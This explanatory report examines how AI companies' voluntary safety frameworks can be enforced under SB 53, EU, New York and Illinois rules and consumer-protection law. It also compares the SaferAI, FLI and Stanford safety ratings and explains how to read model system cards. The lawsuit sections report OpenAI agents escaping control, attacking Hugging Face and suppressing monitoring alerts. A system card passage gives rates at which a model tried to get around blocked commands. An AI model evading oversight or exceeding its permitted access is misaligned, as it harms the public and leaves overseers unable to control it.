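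An attorney general could challenge this separation, arguing that a company can't exempt a safety policy from the law by calling it voluntary. SB 53 defines a framework by what it does, as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and both the Responsible Scaling Policy and the Preparedness Framework fit that description rather well. The company would reply that the act requires one framework and that it has plainly said which document that is. No court has publicly settled this point.

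The ban on misleading statements is a more reliable way to enforce the voluntary documents. A covered company may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk, wherever the statement appears. If a company skips half the tests in its voluntary policy but announces that it followed the policy, the announcement could break the law even if the policy has no legal force. But the act exempts statements that the company made in good faith and that were reasonable at the time. Abandoning a sincere promise also doesn't make the original promise a lie, so a company that openly drops a pause commitment, as Anthropic did in February 2026, probably hasn't misled anyone under the act.

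How much a regulator could enforce depends mostly on the type of promise:

- **Publishing something by a date.** This is the easy case. The report is on the website or it isn't.
- **Following an internal procedure**, such as getting the board's approval or running a named test before release. Customers can't see whether this happened, but the attorney general can demand the records. Here the law adds most to what outsiders could do before.
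- **Meeting a standard of judgement**, such as reducing a risk "sufficiently". A court could ask whether the company made an honest assessment. It would need a good deal of expert evidence to decide that the assessment was wrong.
- **Considering an action**, such as a pause. SB 53 can't make this kind of promise any firmer.

A company can also change a promise before keeping it becomes inconvenient. SB 53 allows up to 30 days to publish a material change and the reasons for it, and does not require the new version to be as strict as the old one. The published reasons are still useful, because the act forbids a company from explaining a change dishonestly.

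### Europe, New York and Illinois

The European Union asks more of companies than California does but makes less of it public. In July 2025, the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the binding AI Act. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

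Companies that sign the code's safety chapter have to assess four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. They can't drop one for convenience. The EU AI Office receives the framework and a detailed report on each covered model. The public gets only summaries, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. A company could therefore fully comply while publishing very little for its European subscribers.

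Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million, which would probably concern its finance director more than California's $1 million.

New York and Illinois have followed California's approach, which Ziosi and her co-authors call "trust but verify". Companies design and disclose their own risk management, and government bodies check their claims. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. As in California, the attorney general brings cases under the act.

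Illinois's SB 315 requires annual independent audits from 2028, whereas SB 53 only requires a company to describe how it uses outside assessors. An auditor with access to internal records could check whether a company follows the procedures it promised, which customers can't observe. The benefit to customers will depend on how much of each audit the public can read and whether the auditor is free to criticize the company that pays it.

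Two California bills deal with that last problem. The 2025 version of SB 813 would have let the state approve private bodies to certify AI models, and AB 1405 would have set up a public register of AI auditors with rules for their conduct. Neither would have given customers a direct claim against a developer that broke its framework.

The main new federal commitment is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it directly. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of OpenAI, SpaceX, Meta, Anthropic, Nvidia and Google signed a White House accord on "super intelligence", the president's preferred term for AI. According to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*, the accord is a "statement of principles" under which the companies will hold themselves to "robust internal controls".

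The federal government could also weaken the state laws. SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law pre-empts it, and Congress could override a state statute. In 2025 Trump signed an executive order aimed at blocking state AI safety laws, but an executive order can't repeal them.

### Accusations and findings

The best-known case of a missing document predates SB 53. In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4 without a model report, although it had signed the Seoul commitments on transparency the year before. It published the report in August, about six weeks late. Nobody disputes the delay, but it broke no California law at the time. The same release today would clearly violate SB 53, and it would be one of the few violations that a customer could spot without expertise. xAI's final framework also left out thresholds that had appeared in its draft. That is harder to call a broken promise, since companies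 publish drafts expecting to revise them, but anyone who had relied on the draft lost those thresholds.

The first prominent accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026, OpenAI launched GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that it treated as High for cybersecurity. Fortune (2026) reported a claim by the Midas Project, a watchdog group, that OpenAI had broken the law by failing to follow its own framework. At that level, the framework called for special safeguards against a model's own misbehaviour, which the group said OpenAI had not put in place before the launch.

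OpenAI disputed this. It read the framework as requiring those safeguards only if a model combined strong cyber abilities with the ability to work independently for long periods, and it did not think GPT-5.3-Codex could work that way. It accepted that the wording was ambiguous.

The dispute is a good test of what SB 53 can do. OpenAI wrote an ambiguous sentence and then interpreted it in its own favour, roughly as critics of vague frameworks had predicted. Under a voluntary policy, OpenAI's interpretation would have been final, but under SB 53 a court could decide what the sentence meant, though only if the attorney general sues. The act's good-faith exemption covers statements and does not mention failures to comply with a framework, so an honest misreading might reduce the penalty without removing the violation. As of late November 2026, there was no publicly known penalty or court finding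 under SB 53, and the Midas Project's claim about GPT-5.3-Codex remains an allegation.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation over the Hugging Face attack in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legal demand for information, at the end of the month. His office's announcement, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Department of Justice, 2026), said it was also monitoring the whole AI industry's compliance with state law. *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office) describes a letter from a coalition of 15 states that wanted answers about the breach. *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks* (Tom's Hardware) points out that a subpoena is not a finding that a company broke the law,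 and the states' letter is not one either.

### When a safety claim is deceptive marketing

On 16 November Bonta sued OpenAI under much older law than SB 53. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), he claims that OpenAI's unsafe testing is a public nuisance, a harm to the community at large. He also claims that OpenAI broke California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, partly by making misleading statements about the safety of its development and testing.

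The second claim is the one that matters for safety frameworks because it treats a company's assurances about catastrophic risk as part of how it does business with the public. The filing refers to "misleading statements to consumers and the public", according to AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, the state alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested under strict controls and constant oversight while missing or ignoring signs that its agents were escaping.

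Some of the alleged facts come from the investigation. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports the state's claim that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, a higher number than it had given the public. OpenAI reported these cases itself, and they were not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. If the number is right, the attorney general learned something by questioning the company that no customer could have found in a framework or a model report. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that, according to Bonta's office, OpenAI has still not answered some of the office's detailed questions.

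OpenAI responded that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Its spokesman told the Associated Press that the company had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards since the attack (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). The objection has some merit, because the state's case draws partly on OpenAI's own disclosures, including an October report that internal agents could suppress monitoring alerts. Companies that see a rival's disclosures used as evidence may decide to publish less. But if companies could make reassuring statements without any legal risk, customers would have little reason to believe them. SB 53 addresses this tension with a good-faith exemption. The Unfair Competition Law is harsher, since a statement can violate it by being likely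 to deceive the public, whatever the company intended.

The state is asking for penalties of $2,500 per violation, so 400 violations would match SB 53's $1 million. Courts can count each misleading message as a separate violation, and the totals can become very large. In 2022 a California appeal court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh, at $1,250 per violation. Bonta also wants OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. The unlawful-practices part of the statute lets a plaintiff base a claim on breaches of other laws, so SB 53 could still become part of the case. No court has ruled on any of these claims.

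Other states have used deceptive-marketing law over more ordinary harms. Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 1 June 2026 under its Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act, among other grounds, seeking up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land (2026). The Florida Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI falsely assured users that ChatGPT was safe while the product encouraged self-harm and violence. The Associated Press counted at least eight states with suits about chatbots hurting children or deceiving adults. These cases fit more easily into consumer law because the person who was reassured is also the person who was hurt. Florida has since asked a court to stop OpenAI's work on frontier models unless the company accepts third-party oversight.

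### What a customer can do alone

Federal law gives individual consumers almost no way to enforce these commitments. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive business practices, and the commission treats a claim as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decision. A false statement about safety testing could qualify, but only the commission can enforce the section. Its earlier AI cases mostly concerned claims about what a product could do, such as DoNotPay's claim to offer a "robot lawyer", rather than how carefully a company had tested for catastrophic risk.

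California law is more favorable to consumers. A customer can sue under the Unfair Competition Law if an unfair practice cost them money or property. In *Kwikset v. Superior Court* (2011), the state's supreme court held that people who bought locks because of a false "Made in U.S.A." label had lost money, even though the locks worked. A subscriber could similarly argue that they paid $20 a month because the company falsely said it tested its models in a certain way.

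Statements about a company's conduct can count as marketing too. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), the same court held that Nike's public statements about working conditions in its suppliers' factories could be commercial speech, even though they did not concern the quality of its shoes. The state may punish commercial speech if it is misleading. A safety framework resembles those statements more than it resembles a product label, since it describes how the company behaves and most of the people it might protect are not customers. Nike settled, so the case never established whether its statements were false.

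A subscriber who sued would still have to show that they relied on the safety claim, and hardly anyone chooses a chatbot after reading the company's framework. The claim would also have to be specific, because courts usually treat vague praise as puffery, which no reasonable buyer would take as a statement of fact. "Robust internal controls" sounds a lot like puffery. The usual remedy is a refund and perhaps an order to stop making the claim, so one person's case might be worth a few hundred dollars. Customers could join in a class action, but OpenAI's terms for American users have sent most disputes to individual arbitration.

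It is less clear whether a customer could use a breach of SB 53 itself as the unlawful practice. Only the attorney general can seek the act's civil penalty, but the act preserves rights and remedies under other laws. In *Rose v. Bank of America* (2013), California's supreme court let customers base an unfair-competition claim on a federal banking law that gave them no right to sue. A customer who lost money might be able to do the same with SB 53, though a company would argue that the legislature meant to leave enforcement to the state.

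Business buyers have the simpler option of writing the promise into the contract, while a consumer who pays by the month has to accept the standard terms. A company that spends millions on an AI service can ask the developer to follow a named version of its framework, give notice before weakening it, and let the buyer leave without penalty if it does. If the developer agrees, the buyer could sue over a breach without proving deception or waiting for an attorney general to act.

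## How do independent ratings grade the companies, and do they agree?

Few customers will read one safety framework, let alone twelve, so most can compare companies only if someone else reads the frameworks and publishes a score. Three safety ratings cover most of the leading developers. SaferAI scores the promises in companies' frameworks. The Future of Life Institute has a panel of experts judge what companies do as well as what they promise. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025), a project based at Stanford University, scores how much companies disclose.

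| Rating | What it measures | Method | Companies | Top score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SaferAI (Stelling and colleagues, March 2026) | Promises on paper | 65 weighted criteria | 12 | Anthropic, 34% |
| Future of Life Institute, July 2026 | Expert judgement, mostly of practice | 37 indicators, seven reviewers, no fixed weights | 9 | Anthropic, C+ |
| Stanford (Wan and colleagues, December 2025) | Openness | 100 indicators, one point each | 13 | IBM, 95 out of 100 |

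All three ratings put Anthropic above OpenAI and xAI below both, but they disagree about the companies in between. None of them verifies what a company does in private. SaferAI takes the frameworks at face value, the institute has to assume official reports are truthful, and the Stanford team works from what companies publish or send in. A company could therefore skip half its promised tests without disclosing it and keep its place in all three rankings.

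### SaferAI marks the promises

Stelling and colleagues divide their 65 criteria into four dimensions: identifying risks, analysing them (including how much risk the company will accept), treating them with safeguards, and governance (who decides and who checks). For each criterion, a researcher looks for particular commitments in the framework and gives a mark of 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%, where 0% means the company never mentions the subject and 100% means its treatment is exemplary. Definite promises earn higher marks than tentative wording such as "we may consider". Two other researchers then review all the marks for consistency.

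The Future of Life Institute's scoring sheet, *Risk Governance* (2025), has enough detail to follow the arithmetic. Under decision-making, Anthropic got 25% for naming someone responsible for each risk, 0% for a management risk committee, 75% for rules on whether to go ahead with a model, and 75% for procedures after an incident. These four criteria counted equally, so the decision-making score was (25 + 0 + 75 + 75) / 4 = 43.75, or about 44%. Decision-making made up a quarter of the governance score, and governance a quarter of the total, so each criterion was worth 1/4 × 1/4 × 1/4, or about 1.6%, of the final score.

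On the same sheet, xAI scored 75% for naming people responsible for risks, three times Anthropic's mark, but only 10% for its rules on whether to go ahead. A customer would probably care more about the rules, but can't tell from an overall score which of the two a company is good at.

In the 2026 results, Anthropic scores 34% and OpenAI 33%, followed by G42, an Abu Dhabi company, with 24%. The median is 18%, and Cohere comes last with 8%. These scores are low, but SaferAI holds AI companies to the standards of much older industries. A fairer benchmark is the 51% that a company would score if it adopted the best provision any of the twelve has written for each criterion. Anthropic's score is two-thirds of that, and the median is about one-third.

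That ceiling is 75% for governance, where a company could improve mostly by copying its peers, but only 28% for risk analysis, where no company has written much worth copying.

Percentages from different ratings aren't on the same scale. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a research centre at Cambridge, gave Amazon 58% and the top company 82% in a rapid review of companies' safety policies. SaferAI now gives Amazon 18%. The two teams used different criteria and read different documents, so the lower score doesn't mean that Amazon became less safe.

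SaferAI also credits a company for having a process without judging whether it is any good. A company can earn a high mark for defining a threshold even if the threshold is so high that a dangerous model would not reach it. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this, and disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, the company in third place. They publish the quotation and reasoning behind each of their 780 marks, so readers can check whether G42's were generous.

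The scores also go out of date. Anthropic's 34% is for version 2.2 of its policy, which still had the unconditional pause commitment. Anthropic is now on version 3.4. According to the Future of Life Institute, SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026, but this section uses the scores from the March paper.

### How the weights decide a close race

SaferAI counts its four dimensions equally. That is a reasonable default, but it is a choice, and the gap between the top two companies depends on it. These are the scores for the five companies that the Future of Life Institute also covers:

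| Company | Identifying risks | Analysing risks | Safeguards | Governance | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34.25% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33.25% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21.25% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 11% | 20.25% |
| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16.00% |

Anthropic leads OpenAI by one point because of its governance score. If a rater gave governance half the weight of each other dimension, Anthropic would score (26 + 21 + 41 + 24.5) / 3.5 = 32.1% and OpenAI would score (32 + 28 + 38 + 17.5) / 3.5 = 33.0%, which would put OpenAI first.

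Both weightings are defensible. Good governance makes a company more likely to keep its other promises, which is a reason to count it fully. But a well-designed committee can't do much with a framework that doesn't specify which test results are alarming, and OpenAI does better there.

Meta's one-point lead over Google DeepMind is just as fragile. It comes entirely from governance, where Meta scored 15% and Google DeepMind 11%. Their scores on the other three dimensions add up to the same total, 70. If safeguards counted double, Google DeepMind would lead by 21.6% to 21.0%.

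### The Future of Life Institute asks a panel

The institute covers more ground and leaves more to judgement. For the Summer 2026 edition, the Future of Life Institute collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June and sorted it into 37 indicators across six domains:

- risk assessment, meaning the tests a company has actually run
- current harms, including safety benchmarks, privacy and serious incidents
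- safety frameworks
- existential safety, meaning plans for controlling far more capable AI
- governance and accountability, including protection for whistleblowers
- information sharing.

Seven outside specialists in machine learning and AI policy then read the evidence and gave each company a letter grade for each domain they were assigned. They could decide how much weight to give each indicator within a domain. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades for each domain, then averaged the six domain scores to get an overall score. Anthropic came first with 2.66 on the American grade-point scale, where an A is 4.0 and an A+ is 4.3. OpenAI had 2.28, Google DeepMind 2.01 and Meta 1.32. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each received a D-, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

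Because reviewers can consider conduct, they can mark down a company whose practice contradicts its policy. Meta's written whistleblowing policy looked reasonable, for example, but the panel lowered its grade because the company had enforced a non-disparagement agreement, a contract that forbids someone to criticise it. The panel also considered when tests took place, and OpenAI disclosed that outside testers had finished only after a period of broad use inside the company. SaferAI's method can't account for either fact, because neither is in a framework.

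Outsiders can't reconstruct the grades because the institute keeps each reviewer's grades confidential, though it publishes the evidence and quotes some of the reviewers' comments. Readers can't tell whether a C means that every reviewer gave a C or that the panel split between B and D.

A small difference in score can change a company's letter grade. OpenAI scored 2.28 overall, which the report's table lists as a C and its text calls a C+. Axios also reported a C. A C+ is worth 2.3, and the letters in the table are all consistent with rounding down, so OpenAI seems to have missed the higher grade by 0.02. If all seven reviewers graded a domain and one of them had given OpenAI a B instead of a C, its overall score would have risen by 1/7 × 1/6, or about 0.024, which would have been just about enough for a C+.

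Companies can also influence their grades by cooperating. In April the institute sent each company a 35-question survey, and the five that replied (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai) are the five with the highest grades. Careful companies may be more willing to answer, but companies that reply can also get credit for practices outsiders wouldn't have known about, and taking part in the survey is itself one of the indicators. xAI replied for earlier editions but not this one, and it fell from fourth place to seventh. The reviewers had other reasons to mark it down, including Grok's reported mass production of sexual images of children, so the missing survey can't fully explain the drop.

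Some indicators reflect the institute's own views on AI policy. One records whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 statement, organised by the institute, calling for a ban on superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that it would be safe. A customer who cares about catastrophic risk but opposes a ban would have reason to leave this indicator out, although it is only one of 37.

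Most chatbot users may find the grade for current harms more helpful than the overall grade. In that domain, Anthropic has a B-, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a C-, Meta and DeepSeek a D-, and xAI and Mistral an F. Meta is therefore behind Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, two Chinese companies that it beats easily overall. Even for current harms, benchmarks cover only part of what can go wrong, and the institute says its approach probably understates real harm. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) describes the index as more useful for comparing how vendors govern themselves than for ranking products.

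The grades also have a June cut-off, so they don't reflect the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July or the pauses in training that followed. A customer who looked up OpenAI's C in the autumn would have seen a grade that didn't take into account the most widely reported safety failure of the year.

### Stanford counts disclosures

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much companies disclose, and much of what it covers has little to do with catastrophic risk. Wan and colleagues give a company one point for each of 100 indicators on which it discloses enough. Thirty-four indicators concern what goes into a model, such as the sources of its training data, the pay of data labellers, and the water its data centres use. Another 30 concern the model itself, including its abilities, its risks and the tests of both. The last 36 concern how people use the model and what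 happens when something goes wrong. Disclosing risk thresholds, which are central to a safety framework, earns one point, the same as disclosing water use.

IBM scored 95, the highest score in the index's three editions, while xAI and the image generator Midjourney tied for last with 14. Yet IBM had not published a full safety framework when it got that score. A very open company may say little about catastrophic risk, perhaps because its models are too weak to pose much of it. Openness makes a company's other claims easier for customers to check, but it doesn't measure safety.

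Companies that sell mainly to businesses were much more open than those that sell to consumers or to both. The top three, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all focus on business buyers and averaged 78. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 36. Individual users seem to get the least information from the companies they use most. Business buyers may get more because they ask for it before signing a contract, but the index can't establish the cause.

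The average across all 13 companies was 40.69 (the paper's abstract gives 40 and the project's website 41), down from 58 in 2024. Several things changed at once, so the drop does not necessarily mean that the industry became much more secretive in a single year.

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that this edition was the first to change the indicators, and that the team made several of them stricter so that a vague disclosure would no longer earn a point. A company that published the same information in both years could therefore have lost points.

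The companies in the index also changed. DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney joined with scores of 32, 26, 14 and 14. The other nine average (529 − 86) / 9, or about 49, so without the four new companies the fall would be 9 points instead of 17. Five of the companies from 2024 are missing from the new average.

The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report on their own transparency also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. This matters because companies had used the 2024 reports to reveal information they had never published, worth an average of 16.6 indicators each. Much of the rise from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024 came from the switch to company-submitted reports. The team had to prepare Anthropic's and Mistral's 2025 reports itself.

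But some of the decline is real. AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 and no longer does. Meta lost 29 points even though it prepared its own report in both years, so non-participation can't explain its drop. Mistral lost 37 points, OpenAI 14 and Anthropic 5. The tougher indicators applied to all of them, which suggests that the new method alone doesn't explain why their losses differ so much.

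### The same five companies in three rankings

SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute both cover Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The Stanford index also covers them, but includes Google DeepMind as part of Google.

| Company | SaferAI score | Institute's overall score | Institute's grade for frameworks | Stanford rank among the five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 2.66 | B- | 1 |
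| OpenAI | 33% | 2.28 | C+ | 3 |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 2.01 | C | 2 |
| Meta | 21% | 1.32 | C- | 4 |
| xAI | 16% | 0.65 | D | 5 |

A rank correlation measures how far two rankings agree, from 1 if they are identical to −1 if one is the reverse of the other. SaferAI and the institute differ only on Google DeepMind and Meta, each by one place. The squared differences add up to 1 + 1 = 2, so the correlation is 1 − (6 × 2) / (5 × 24) = 0.9. The correlation is also 0.9 between the institute and Stanford, and 0.7 between SaferAI and Stanford.

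Some of this apparent strong agreement is surely real. If the raters worked independently, chance alone would produce a correlation of 0.9 or higher about 4% of the time, because only five of the 120 possible orders of five companies match a given ranking that closely. But the raters don't work independently. For its safety frameworks domain, the Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's indicators and draws on evidence that SaferAI supplied. For existential safety, it uses the record of published research kept by AI Lab Watch, a scorecard run by Zach Stein-Perlman. If SaferAI overlooked an important passage in a framework, the institute's panel might never see it either.

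It is therefore more surprising that the two ratings disagree about Google DeepMind and Meta. SaferAI ranks Meta higher, but the institute's reviewers rank Google DeepMind higher, even when they grade only the frameworks, using indicators borrowed from SaferAI. There are at least three possible reasons.

The simplest explanation for the differences in ratings is that the raters read different texts. The institute's reviewers had version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework and version 2 of Meta's, both published in April 2026, after SaferAI's March paper.

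The raters also reward different things. SaferAI gives credit for explicit commitments. Stelling and colleagues say that Meta is more explicit about how disasters might unfold and about monitoring its models after release, while Google DeepMind relies more on discretionary phrases. The Future of Life Institute's review panel could also consider whether a commitment was adequate. In December 2025 the institute credited Meta with the only outcome-based thresholds but thought it set its trigger for safeguards too high. In 2026 the panel praised Meta's threat modelling but found its treatment of chemical and biological risks inadequate, and it gave Google DeepMind credit for its security levels. A framework that states a weak standard clearly can therefore do well with SaferAI and badly with the panel.

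SaferAI scores the two companies only one point apart, and the institute grades them one notch apart on frameworks, so the two raters barely disagree on that domain. The larger difference in the institute's overall scores, 2.01 versus 1.32, comes mainly from other domains, such as current harms and existential safety.

According to Stelling and colleagues, AI Lab Watch puts Google DeepMind much further ahead of Meta, with scores of 20% and 5%. Like the institute, it rates much more than frameworks. It was last updated on 15 September 2025, so a customer shouldn't use it to judge either company's current practice.

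### What investors learned from ESG ratings

Investors have faced this problem for longer with ESG ratings, which score companies on their environmental, social and governance record. Several agencies publish these ratings, and they often disagree about the same company. Florian Berg, Julian Kölbel and Roberto Rigobon compared six agencies in *Aggregate Confusion* (2022) and found correlations between pairs of agencies ranging from 0.38 to 0.71, with an average of 0.54. Credit ratings from different agencies agree far more closely, probably because the agencies are all predicting the same thing, whether a borrower will repay.

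The economists attributed 56% of the disagreement to measurement, meaning that agencies assessed the same subject, such as labour practices, and reached different conclusions about the same company. Differences in which subjects the agencies covered accounted for 38%, and differences in how much weight they gave each subject accounted for 6%.

AI safety ratings have all three problems. They differ in scope, since the institute covers military use and Stanford covers water consumption, while SaferAI covers neither. The differences in Google DeepMind's and Meta's grades for frameworks seem to come at least partly from measurement. The weights decide whether Anthropic or OpenAI comes first in SaferAI's table, but only because the two are so close. If the ESG result also holds for AI safety ratings, checking how a rater arrived at each mark will usually matter more than arguing about weights.

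The correlations of 0.7 and 0.9 don't prove that AI ratings are more reliable than ESG ratings, because they are rank correlations for only five companies. Swapping two adjacent companies in one ranking lowers a perfect correlation from 1 to 0.9. The five also include clear leaders and a clear laggard, which makes agreement easier. A better test would include more mid-ranked companies, where raters have the most room to disagree.

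Berg and his co-authors also found a rater effect, in which an agency that thought well of a company overall tended to give it higher marks on individual subjects. The same could happen on the institute's panel, whose members may grade one company in several domains. Anthropic leads in five of the six domains. It may deserve those grades, or a good general reputation may be raising them where the evidence is thin. The institute could let outsiders test this by publishing each reviewer's grades without the reviewer's name.

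### Reading a gap between two scores

A large gap between two companies' scores is informative if it remains when the dimensions are weighted differently. OpenAI scores higher than Google DeepMind on all four of SaferAI's dimensions, so no choice of weights could put Google DeepMind ahead. Anthropic scores higher than xAI on three and ties on the fourth, and it is also far ahead in the other two ratings. A customer can reasonably conclude that Anthropic has promised and disclosed more than xAI, and that experts who have studied the evidence think better of its practice. That is some reason to trust Anthropic more, but it doesn't show that a particular answer from Claude is safer than one from Grok, or that Anthropic's safeguards would stop a determined attacker.

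Small gaps between companies' total scores are best treated as ties. Under the 2025 weights, raising a company's mark from 0% to 75% on just one of SaferAI's decision-making criteria would add about 1.2 points to its total, more than the gap between Anthropic and OpenAI. Stelling and colleagues accept that reasonable evaluators might disagree about individual marks. Someone choosing between Claude and ChatGPT would do better to compare the companies on the dimension they care about most.

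Changes in a company's grade between years are the hardest to interpret, because the rating method may have changed more than the company. SaferAI based its first results, which TIME reported in October 2024 (Chow, 2024), on all of a company's public documents, but it now rates only the frameworks. Grades were then out of 5, as *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management* explains, so they can't be compared with today's percentages. The Future of Life Institute's method has changed less, but between December 2025 and July 2026 it added indicators on serious incidents and military use, and one new reviewer joined the panel. OpenAI's grade fell from C+ to C over that period, but its score could have dropped by only a few hundredths of a point.

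A steady score can also mislead. Anthropic scored 2.64 in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025), 2.67 that December, according to DIGIT, and 2.66 in July 2026. It withdrew its unconditional promise to pause between the December and July editions, yet its overall score fell by only 0.01.

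## How can two companies' model reports be compared?

Safety ratings grade companies and are often months old. Someone choosing between two current models has to read the model reports, which are hard to set side by side because each company picks its own tests, thresholds and layout. A careful reader can still learn a good deal by working in this order:

1. Match the models by release date, and note which version of each report you have.
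2. List the risks that each report covers.
3. Translate the companies' threshold names into plain descriptions.
4. Check how the testers ran each test: which tools the model had, how hard they tried to draw out its abilities, and whether the safeguards were on.
5. See who ran it.
6. Find the decision that followed.
7. Write down what is missing.

### Matching the reports

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September 2026. The closest match from Anthropic is its *System Card* (2026) of 1 September, which covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. These are one model with two levels of safeguards, and Anthropic called that model its most capable at the time.

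Claude Opus 5.5 followed on 22 September. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model related to Astra, on the same day, so a buyer considering Opus 5.5 has reason to look at Sol too. Sol's results are in an appendix to the Astra report. Based on these, OpenAI rates Sol as High for cybersecurity, while it rates Astra as Critical.

Google's reports are harder to compare because the company splits its results between two kinds of document. According to Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety*, full test results are in safety reports and summaries are in model cards. The safety report for Gemini 3 Pro dates from the model's release in November 2025, about ten months before Astra. Google's newer flagship, Gemini 4 Argon, has a model card dated 13 October 2026. A reader therefore has to choose between an old report and a recent summary, and a short document isn't evidence of little testing.

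Comparing the reports' dates also takes care, because Google DeepMind's *Model cards* gives only one date for each card, which may be when Google published it or when Google last changed it. Fortune (2025) found that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, and that the card was still missing a week after Google first described it as "forthcoming". Google's list now dates that card to 27 June 2025, so the list doesn't show the delay.

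OpenAI keeps a change log, which is more helpful. Within three weeks of releasing Astra, it had corrected some health scores, added warnings about what its alignment tests can establish, removed a chart that might confuse readers, and updated several tests. The main text gives 5% as the share of runs in which Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to get around a blocked command. The appendix, which uses a slightly newer version of the test, gives 7.3%. Both figures are correct, so anyone who quotes one should say which version of the test it came from.

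Some reports also depend on earlier ones. In July, Anthropic noted in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 that the model was no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had already assessed. OpenAI skipped its tests for Critical biological ability on GPT-6 Luna because Luna had scored below GPT-5.6 Sol on every test for High ability. It makes sense to spend less effort on a weaker model, but the reader has to find the full tests in the stronger model's report.

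### Translating the threshold names

OpenAI uses "Critical" for the higher of its two thresholds and applies it separately to biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2 cover only chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for new ones. Google calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines these as levels at which a model could pose severe risk without additional mitigations, so Google's "Critical" doesn't mean the top of a scale.

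Readers can't tell which model is ahead from one headline that Astra is Critical and another that a Claude model has passed CB-1, because the first is about hacking and the second is about known weapons. OpenAI's nearest equivalent to CB-1 is its High threshold for biology, which it treats Astra as having reached. Its nearest equivalent to CB-2 is its Critical threshold for biology, which Astra did not reach.

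Even the two companies' most similar thresholds differ. A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold for biology if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the whole engineering cycle without a person. A model used to reach Anthropic's threshold for new weapons if it could significantly help threat actors. According to thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.8*, a model now reaches it only if it could "functionally substitute for scarce human expertise" of the kind that world-leading specialists have. Anthropic calls this change a revision in its policy but a clarification in its report on Opus 4.8.

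thezvi argues that the new threshold is strictly harder to reach, which seems right. A model that helped attackers mainly by saving them months of work could have counted under the old wording and might not count now. Two Claude models with the same abilities could therefore get different answers, depending on when Anthropic tested them.

In its *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report*, Google DeepMind begins by looking for scenarios in which the model could plausibly give attackers enough help to cause severe additional harm. It acknowledges that its estimates of that harm are highly uncertain because there is so little historical data.

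The thresholds for AI research are even further apart. A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold when it is worth roughly as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. Anthropic's threshold is met when a model could replace all of Anthropic's researchers, or when the pace of AI progress doubles. A model could easily pass OpenAI's threshold and fall far short of Anthropic's, so "below the threshold" is a stronger reassurance from OpenAI than from Anthropic.

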